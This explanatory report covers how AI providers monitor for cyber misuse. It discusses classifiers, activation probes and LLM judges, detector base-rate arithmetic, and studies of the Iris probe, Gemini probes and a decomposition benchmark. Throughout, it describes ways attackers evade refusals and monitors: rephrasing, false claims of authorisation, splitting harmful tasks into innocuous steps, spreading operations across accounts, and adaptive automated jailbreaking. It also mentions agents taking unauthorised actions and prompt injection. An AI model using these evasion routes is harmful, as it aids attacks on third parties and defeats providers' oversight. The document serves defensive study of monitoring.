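# How reliably usage monitoring catches cyber misuse of frontier AI models

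## What usage monitoring does and how its reliability is measured

In usage monitoring, the company that hosts an AI model inspects what customers ask and what the model does, to find and stop prohibited use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models (LLMs) on their own computers and sell access through an app or an API, a connection over which a customer's own software sends requests. Both companies forbid customers to use the models to attack other people's systems. The rule's value depends on how often the company notices breaches, which can do more harm as models become more skilled. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection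 of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Black October for the following month, when LLMs uncovered critical flaws in widely used software and cyber attacks increased generally.

A provider can monitor usage because the model runs on its machines and every request passes through them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report on detecting AI-driven attacks that the provider can't monitor an attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware.

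### What a provider can see

The most basic material for monitoring is text, meaning the prompts a customer types and the answers the model returns. Many customers now use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by calling tools. A tool call might run a command, read a file or open a web page, and the result comes back to the model as more text. A session is one continuous interaction between a user and a model, including any tool use, and researchers call its record a trace. The trace of an intrusion can record much of the intrusion, such as the network scan, the errors the target returned and perhaps a listing of the stolen files.

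Besides the text, providers have the ordinary records of an online business, including registration details, payment methods, and the times and volume of use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), investigators compare signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity with typical use, and check their own data against outside material such as code repositories and industry reporting.

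The provider never sees some of the facts that matter most. A trace may contain a claim that a server's owner agreed to a test, but it usually contains no proof. The provider does not see what a customer did with code after copying it elsewhere, or what the same person asked a rival company's model. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no copy of their conversations.

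### From a flag to a ban

Take an invented case. A customer gives an agent the address of a company's mail server and asks it to find a way in.

At OpenAI, a fast topical classifier first checks only whether the conversation is about a subject under special safeguards (cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry). A conversation about recipes gets no further checks, but the mail-server request goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This is a second language model, specially trained, that sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue.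 Anthropic also has a milder option than blocking, which is to add instructions to the model's standing ones when a classifier detects a possible attempt to write malware, steering the answer elsewhere.

These are forms of real-time blocking, meaning monitoring that can stop a request or response before it is complete. A blocked customer can still rephrase the request and try again, so flags also count against the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of guidance for API customers, warns that they may temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business customer assigns each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

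The next stage is offline review, in which software or investigators analyse stored activity. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. Requests that look tolerable individually may look harmful when analysed this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators work. Their leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They establish what the user was doing and how, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts involved. They then use the findings to improve the classifiers and, where relevant, share them with governments and other partners. OpenAI describes a similar range of responses, with steps short of a ban: extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or the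 loss of advanced cyber capabilities only.

Real-time blocking has to check everything, so each check must be fast and inexpensive to run. Alfano and colleagues note that having a second LLM read every step of an agent's work is often impractical for this reason. A real-time check also has to decide after seeing only the start of a session. Offline review can consider the whole session and the account's history, but it finds misuse only after it has happened. Anthropic has called its investigators a "safety net" for harms that its standard automated detection did not catch.

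### Refusals and access control

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) distinguishes monitoring from two safeguards that are easily confused with it, "behavioral alignment" and "access control". The Forum is the industry body of the leading AI developers.

Behavioural alignment includes trained refusals, for which the developer teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Users can sometimes get around these refusals by lying, because the model has little information beyond the conversation. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of its models, Opus 5. A monitor is a separate system, so a lie that deceives the model may not get past the monitor.

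Access control determines who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use, before they send any requests. One form is vetted access, in which the provider gives looser safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

In practice the three affect one another. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses that account a broader range of cyber requests, including most of the ambiguous ones it would normally allow. This makes the monitor's reliability harder to measure, because an attack that fails when the model refuses is not evidence that the monitor works. A customer or regulator may care about a test of the whole system, but such a test does not show how much monitoring contributed to the result.

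### Why cyber misuse is hard to recognise

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points. These security professionals scan networks, guess passwords, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and move from one machine to the next. Intruders do the same things, often with the same tools, and may send a model the same request word for word. Anthropic writes in its account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Security people call such activity dual-use, meaning it serves both attackers and defenders.

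Some cyber requests are more ambiguous than others. Anthropic sorts them into four categories: prohibited use, such as building ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as exploit development and penetration testing; low-risk dual use; and benign use, such as fixing a known flaw. Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but Anthropic includes them because of the harm they can do. Alfano and colleagues similarly treat patch development as always harmless and credential theft as always harmful, while they classify a network scan by its purpose.

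The text of a request usually reveals little about the user's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that detecting malicious intent in cyber requests is very difficult, and that effective screening often needs other clues, such as who the user is and what kind of target is involved. Even a better classifier cannot distinguish a malicious request from a legitimate one if their wording and context are identical. Providers therefore have to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" that blocks many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

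### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Four quantities describe how well a detector performs.

- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all use that is harmful before anyone applies a detector.

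Recall and the false-positive rate belong to the detector at a given setting, and lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both. Precision depends on the base rate as well. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction is the share of all cases that are true alarms divided by the share that are alarms of any sort.

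When misuse is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the malicious sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of these 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, a precision of about 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%.

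Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble comes from.

| Invented detector, 100 malicious sessions in 1,000,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Recall 100%, false-positive rate 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

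When attacks are rare, a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, depends much more on its false-positive rate than on its recall. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, the genuine share drops to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would bother to check the alarms.

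Tests of AI systems do not always account for how rare attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They studied agents that an outsider has hijacked by planting instructions in the material the agents read, but the same arithmetic applies to usage monitoring. One of their own detectors scored a randomly chosen attacked session above a clean one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, which is two hundred times the base rate in the invented example, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

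One reason to build monitoring in tiers is that later checks can make up for low precision at the first stage. Suppose a slower second check looks only at the 10,089 alarms in the invented example, and confirms 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain. Precision is now 30%, and a small team can read a few hundred cases but not ten thousand. Recall falls slightly. This calculation is probably too optimistic, because the harmless sessions that set off the first check are those that look most like attacks, and the second check will wrongly confirm some of them for the same reason.

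### How false alarms add up for one user

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny to the provider can still give a heavy user a substantial chance of being wrongly flagged. If each session has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a harmless user with 500 sessions, that chance is about 39% when *p* is 0.1% and over 99% when *p* is 1%.

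Assuming that false alarms are independent is generous, because they do not fall on customers at random. Someone who writes marketing copy may never see one. A penetration tester's sessions resemble both attacks and one another, so whatever sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. The false-positive rate can therefore be very low across all traffic but high among security workers. OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance that legitimate security research and defensive work may occasionally set off its checks, and it offers appeals.

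One remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an older study of network security, analyses policies that include a waiting time, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Similarly, a provider that bans an account only after repeated flags spares some innocent users but gives a real attacker more time to work.

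The formula also applies to attackers. If a detector catches only 20% of malicious sessions and those sessions are independent, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of twenty. But an attacker who has found wording that evades the detector will reuse it, and may spread the twenty sessions over several accounts.

### What "caught" can mean, and when

A provider that reports catching an attacker may mean that it flagged a single request, such as a prompt asking for an exploit, while the rest of the session went ahead. It may also mean that it flagged a whole session because something in the trace triggered an alert, that it identified and banned an account, or that it uncovered the operation, meaning the people behind the attack and all the accounts and tools they were using. An attacker could lose one account and finish the job from another, so a measure based on banned accounts would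 record a success even though the operation continued.

Operations cause the damage, and OpenAI states that it assesses cyber risk "at the operation and campaign level" because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Operations are also the hardest unit to detect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already split their requests among different companies' models, so no single observer has enough data to recognise the whole operation. They cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's Claude.

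The choice of unit also changes the numbers. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per request becomes nearly 10% per session if a session has 100 independent requests. Two detectors with the same published figure may therefore differ almost a hundredfold in how often they raise false alarms, if one figure is per request and the other per session. A single study may use more than one unit. Alfano and colleagues, for example, count harmful material by the chunk (a single request, action or explanation) but set their limit on false alarms by the whole trace.

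None of the four measures takes into account when a flag is raised. An intruder has to find a target, get in, look around and then copy the data out. A flag during the search for a target can prevent the theft. After the data has been copied, the provider can still close the account, warn the victim and improve its classifiers, but it cannot undo the theft. Both cases count equally towards recall. Abbasi and colleagues state that their detectors read finished sessions, so their recall counts hijackings found afterwards, and they do not claim that any were prevented. A monitor that runs during the session can also be too late. OpenAI runs one alongside Astra to look for actions the user did not authorise, and cautions that harm can occur before it intervenes. The time available to intervene is also shrinking. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks,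 according to which the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly as a year earlier.

### Tests with known answers and cases with an unknown total

In a test with known answers, researchers run the detector on sessions or prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and count how many of each it flags. Only this kind of evidence yields a recall and a false-positive rate directly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports one such test from early 2025, in which researchers at the French organisation CeSIA tried several commercial and open-source filters on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised variants. They could not include the monitors that the leading AI companies run on their own models, because outsiders have no access to those monitors.

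The companies also test their own monitors, and the results depend on which cases they include. OpenAI builds its test data from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet observed in use. These cases are deliberately hard, which may make the monitor look worse than it is in daily use. However, the test could also make the monitor look better than it is, because investigators can only supply cases that somebody noticed, and no test set includes a type of attack that nobody has noticed or imagined. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep measuring after release, because a safeguard can become less effective as attackers learn ways around it.

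Real cases involve genuine attackers using their own methods, but nobody knows how many other attackers there were. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, along with 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded. The bans cover all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported countries, so the figure is not a count of hackers. Even a count of banned hackers would not be enough to calculate recall, because the number who were never found would still be unknown. The appeals don't provide a false-positive rate either, since some wrongly banned users will not have appealed.

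In principle, a provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the invented example, the detector missed 10 malicious sessions among 989,911 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 sessions, on average, to come across one, and would then have to recognise it as malicious.

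## A cyber-misuse detector tested on known cases

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published a test of their Iris Cyber Probe on cases with known answers. The probe detects attempts to use the company's language model, Beam, for hacking.

Beam's trained refusals do not stop a persistent attacker. The researchers' automated attacker, an AI agent that adapts when the model refuses, got Beam to break Reflection's cyber policy on 84 of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection released Beam's weights, the 501 billion numbers that make up the model, in October, so others can run copies without the probe.

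### How the probe reads a session

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, Beam computes activations in a series of layers. The probe reuses these numbers, so it doesn't need to process the text from scratch. At every token, it goes through four steps:

1. It takes the 5,120 activations that enter one particular layer of Beam.
2. It compresses them into 64 features that proved useful in training for recognising misuse.
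3. It updates a memory of 128 numbers by mixing the new features into what the memory already holds. The memory is set to zero at the start of each session.
4. It converts the memory into a harm score between 0 and 1.

The score after a given token is σ(w · u + b), where *u* is the memory after that token. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The whole probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters.

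The memory helps because the same command can be routine in one session and part of a break-in in another. Alfano and colleagues also trained a probe without a memory, which caught 83.3% of harmful passages in the main test, ten percentage points fewer than Iris. This probe still did fairly well because Beam's activations at each token already reflect some of the earlier text. Since the memory resets for each session, Iris can't connect two sessions by the same attacker.

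### Training on labelled chunks

The training data consists of 52,387 conversations, mostly long sessions in which an agent uses tools. Some come from real deployment, some from the automated attacker, and some from the outside suppliers Gray Swan and Handshake.

A language model judge did all the labelling. It divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it answered a fixed series of questions about Reflection's cyber policy, taking into account the conversation up to that point. Where an answer was uncertain, the judge asked more specific questions or followed both possible answers. It labelled a chunk only if every remaining path led to the same verdict. This produced just over a million labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful.

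Training then adjusted the probe to score tokens high in harmful chunks and low in harmless ones. It put most weight on the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm.

A simpler method would be to give each session one label. Alfano and colleagues tried this with an otherwise identical probe and measured both versions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version trained on chunks scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, and the version trained on whole sessions scored 0.64. The whole-session version was slightly better at telling whether a session contained any harm at all (0.958 against 0.947). That may be enough for an investigator looking for accounts to ban, but a system that has to stop one harmful step and let the rest of the work continue has to locate the harm within the session.

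### Setting the alarm threshold

Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds on 3,846 harmless validation sessions, which they did not use for training or the final test. They set separate thresholds for user requests and the model's output, because harmless requests and harmless outputs tend to receive different scores. They then moved both thresholds together until at most 5% of the harmless sessions triggered any alarm, and repeated the procedure with a limit of 1%.

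The limit applies to whole sessions because one false alarm can interrupt a user's work. The thresholds stayed fixed in all later tests, so the actual false alarm rate in those tests could be higher or lower than 5%.

### Results on the main test

The main test used 6,282 new sessions with 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. For comparison, Alfano and colleagues had three LLM classifiers score the same chunks from 0 to 100. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught the most. It was released in July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes.

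| | Iris, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Iris, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
| Sessions containing harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% limit, the probe leads by twenty points on chunks but only 1.5 points on sessions. Kimi K3 usually detected that something in a session was wrong, but missed many of the individual harmful steps. In one session, a user described destroying billing records as routine housekeeping. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 scored both below its alarm thresholds.

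Both detectors catch much less misuse under the tighter limit on false positives. When the share of harmless sessions flagged falls from about 5% to about 1%, Iris's recall drops by 28 percentage points on chunks and 14 on sessions.

At the 5% limit, Iris also flagged about one in nine harmless chunks, a higher rate than the 5.44% for sessions. Most of these flags came in sessions that also contained harm, where Iris flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions.

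Of the 2,828 sessions that contained harm, the detector first flagged 1,865 before or during the first harmful chunk and 795 after it. It never flagged the other 168.

### Why 93% of chunks is not 93% of attackers

Chunk recall weights each harmful session by its number of harmful chunks, which averaged about nine in the test. If the probe's misses fell at random, it would almost never miss all nine chunks in a session. Yet it missed every harmful chunk in 6% of the harmful sessions. Some of those sessions probably had only one or two harmful chunks, but the misses probably also cluster within sessions, because a probe that fails to recognise an attack at one step is likely to fail at the next.

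The test includes no attackers who come back with new sessions and accounts, so it can't show whether repeated attempts would raise or lower the share of attackers caught. The mix of sessions is also artificial, since 45% contain harm and about a third come from the automated attacker.

### Ordinary coding and single requests

Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. At the 5% limit, it flagged 18 of them (0.56%). At that rate, a provider that stopped every flagged session would interrupt about 5,600 of every million harmless sessions. If 100 sessions per million were malicious, as in the earlier invented example, and the probe caught 94 of them, fewer than 2% of flagged sessions would be malicious.

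The LLM classifiers flagged at most three of the same 3,217 sessions. Their task was easier because they scored whole sessions, using thresholds set for that purpose, while the probe scored one token at a time.

False alarms were more common when the harmless work was about security. CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, includes 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, all of them standalone requests. With its thresholds for the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.93% of the harmless ones.

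Alfano and colleagues compared three LLM classifiers with the probe on these requests, and all three beat it across false-positive rates below 10%. With the stricter thresholds, the classifier built on GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged two of the 750 harmless ones, while Iris caught 67.6% and wrongly flagged fifteen. GLM's result is more useful when attacks are rare because its false-positive rate is lower.

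### A replay of recorded attacks

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours. It succeeded 1,282 times (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts to see which the probe would have flagged.

At the 5% limit, the probe flagged 1,171 successful attempts before Beam's answer began and another 24 during the answer. It missed 87 successes, or 0.56% of all attempts. (The share of coding sessions flagged is also 0.56%, by coincidence.) The result is encouraging for real-time blocking because nearly all the flags came early enough to withhold the whole answer.

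However, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Before monitoring, 77 of the 88 behaviours had at least one successful attempt. With the probe, 16 still had at least one successful attempt that it did not flag. The drop from 77 to 16 is much smaller than the drop from 8.27% to 0.56%, and is a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. It may still understate the probe's effectiveness, because in real use the attacker could lose the account over flagged attempts before one got through.

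The probe was also not running when Shade made its attempts, so Shade could not learn from being flagged. Someone attacking a live system sees which requests fail and can change them. The replay measures how well the probe intercepts attacks designed to beat Beam's refusals. The probe would probably do worse against attacks designed to beat both.

### How far to trust the labels

The same judge labelled the training, validation and test sessions, so a harmful step that both the judge and the probe missed counts as correct. The shared judge may also explain some of the probe's lead over Kimi K3. Iris learned from a million of the judge's decisions, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk, with little time to reason. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can beat an LLM used this way without being better than the slower process that produced the labels.

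When the researchers read chunks from harmful sessions that Iris had flagged but that were labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful. The true false-positive rate on chunks may therefore be lower than 10.83%.

The tests with outside labels are a useful check. The probe flagged 93% of the Shade attacks that Gray Swan's own judge had marked as successful. On CyberSecEval, it flagged only 78.7% of the requests that Meta had labeled harmful. The lower figure may be due to the different labels, or to the lack of a surrounding session.

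Training and testing both excluded chunks that the judge couldn't label. Excluding ambiguous cases usually makes a detector look better than it is, but it can hardly have changed the results here, because only 99 of about 117,000 test chunks had no label. That number is surprisingly small, given that an authorised test and a break-in can look identical. The judge probably gave firm labels to many chunks that security experts would disagree about.

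The probe also did worse on real traffic than on synthetic sessions. At the 5% limit, it caught 97.8% of harmful synthetic sessions and flagged 2.48% of harmless ones, compared with 92.5% and 6.93% for sessions from deployment. The gap in recall widened at the 1% limit, where the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions and 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. A version trained only on synthetic sessions did much worse on deployment and supplier data than one trained on a mixture of all the sources. A new probe is therefore likely to perform worse in its first months of use than in the laboratory, until it has real misuse to train on.

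### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind had already found that probes struggle with text unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested many probe designs on prompts sent to the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Those probes covered only what users typed, while Iris also covers what the model does.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long, because the harmless text diluted the harmful passage. Taking the single highest score instead solved this but caused false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt nearly always contains some token with a high score. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within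 a moving window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts.

They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as an LLM classifier on the same prompts.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
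| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks automatically disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The percentages aren't comparable with those for Iris, because the test data and thresholds differ, but neither kind of detector was better at everything in either study. In the Gemini study, the LLM classifier was better at recognising intent that was disguised or emerged gradually, and the probe raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. On CyberSecEval, Iris raised more false alarms than the LLM classifiers, so whether a probe raises fewer false alarms depends on the particular probe and its training.

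Kramár and colleagues also set the Gemini thresholds to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They reason that attacks are rare and that occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable. This makes sense for a provider with millions of ordinary users, but security workers get more of the interruptions.

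Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

### The cost in speed and hardware

Alfano and colleagues estimate that Iris needs about 700,000 arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3 needs roughly 200 billion per token and must also go back over the earlier conversation for every chunk, although it can reuse most of that work. Running Kimi K3 on every step would take more computing power than running Beam.

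The delay to users depends on more than the amount of computation, because the system holds back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four Nvidia B300 chips and serving 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of the four chips, Beam's output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth chip reserved for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per chip fell by about a fifth. Sharing is therefore cheaper for a provider that can accept slightly slower answers.

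Probes cost little to run, and LLM classifiers are better at some difficult cases, so a provider can combine them in a cascade. The probe classifies prompts that score near either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to an LLM. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. A cascade could also do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

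Anthropic's researchers had reached a similar design in 2025. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation, and worked well as a first stage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using cascades that begin with a probe by that month. Alfano and colleagues did not test Iris in a cascade, but their results suggest that a cascade would help, because the LLM classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Iris on both the coding sessions and the single requests.

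## Detecting harmful tasks that are split into harmless-looking steps

In task decomposition, a user divides a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless on their own. Attackers did this in the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well and how soon monitors recognise such tasks.

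A monitor that judges each message alone can miss a harmful task split into steps, however accurate it is. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the names of a company's staff, and later asks it to send an email. These could be steps in a phishing attack, but many office workers make both requests. Neither request alone is evidence of misuse, and lowering the monitor's alarm threshold would mostly flag ordinary office work.

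A monitor that reads the whole session can assess the requests together. It can also assess the agent's actions instead of the user's words, which often makes the harm easier to recognise. For example, a request to send "the email" may not include the email's text, but the agent's tool call does.

### The test sessions and the monitors

Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, an existing dataset. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The tasks cover fraud and harassment as well as break-ins. The dataset contained only the user's side of each conversation, so Google's open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and tool calls, and made up the results of those calls without running any tools.

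A harder set uses the same 582 harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. This lengthens the average harmful session from 30 messages to 42.

The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations. Three use guard models, which are language models trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. The other 14 are general language models with different instructions, and four of these show the main differences:

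- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The whole-session monitor reads everything so far and rates the intention behind all the tasks together.
- The action monitor also reads everything so far, but rates only what the agent is doing now.
- The quotation monitor works in two stages. One call to the model picks out suspicious passages from the session, and a second call rates the agent from those passages and the user's first message.

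Nine of the remaining ten read the user's requests and the tool results but never the agent's replies.

### The harm window

Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor flagged a harmful session. Pramod and colleagues also check whether the first flag fell within the "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the user's overall goal. Only the first flag counts, because a monitor that blocks harmful sessions would end the session at that flag.

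In one of the harder sessions, the agent drafts an email designed to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The draft harms nobody until someone sends it, so the window opens at message 25, when the agent says it will send the email. The agent then collects the passwords, logs in and gathers financial information. The window closes at message 68, when the agent emails the stolen data to an outside address. By this definition, a flag on the draft would be too early, and one on the agent's final report, at message 71, would be too late.

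This window is unusually long. The median in the decomposition sessions is ten messages.

### Whether a session is harmful

Each monitor scored messages from 1 to 10, and a session's score was its highest message score. The researchers measured how well these scores separate harmful from harmless sessions using the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

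The table shows the results for the ordinary and harder sets combined, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The timed share is the share of harmful sessions first flagged inside the window. Recall and the timed share are the best that each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | Timed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
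| Whole-session | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole session instead of single messages raised the AUC for all nine models that the researchers tested both ways, by between 0.03 and 0.09. Recall can improve much more. With Mistral Small 3.2 as the monitor, recall on the ordinary set was 35% for single messages and 95% for whole sessions. The monitoring model doesn't have to be large. A version of Qwen3.5 with two billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when it read the whole session.

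The single-message monitor still did better than we would expect from the argument against it, probably because some steps in these tasks are recognisable as harmful on their own once the agent explains what it is doing.

Judging actions instead of intentions made little difference to whether a monitor caught these sessions. It mattered far more in the other half of the benchmark, which covers prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. There, the action monitor's AUC was 0.985, while the whole-session monitor's was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the planted instructions were present whether or not the agent obeyed them.

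The harder set had a surprisingly small effect. With Gemma, recall was one to five percentage points lower than on the ordinary set, and no AUC changed by more than 0.012. The timed share fell to 48% for the quotation monitor and 41% for the action monitor. The comparison may overstate the monitors' performance, because longer sessions have more chances to produce one high score, and the harmless sessions stayed the same and averaged only 28 messages.

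All these recall figures depend on a false-positive limit of 10%, which is far too loose when attacks are rare. When the researchers tried a limit of 2% on three of the Gemma monitors in both halves of the benchmark, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold because too many harmless sessions had received the highest possible score.

### When the monitors raised the alarm

The timed shares in the table are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. In a second analysis, they set each threshold beforehand, using 58 harmless sessions that they kept out of the evaluation. The next table shows where each monitor's first flag occurred in that analysis.

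| Monitor | Before the window | In the window | After the window | Never flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Whole-session | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Quotation | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, some by very little. The whole-session monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only that monitor's scores for the agent's messages, its highest timed share rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's.

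To find out what caused the other early flags, the researchers examined 21 of them, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful but had been mislabeled. There was no good reason for the remaining flag.

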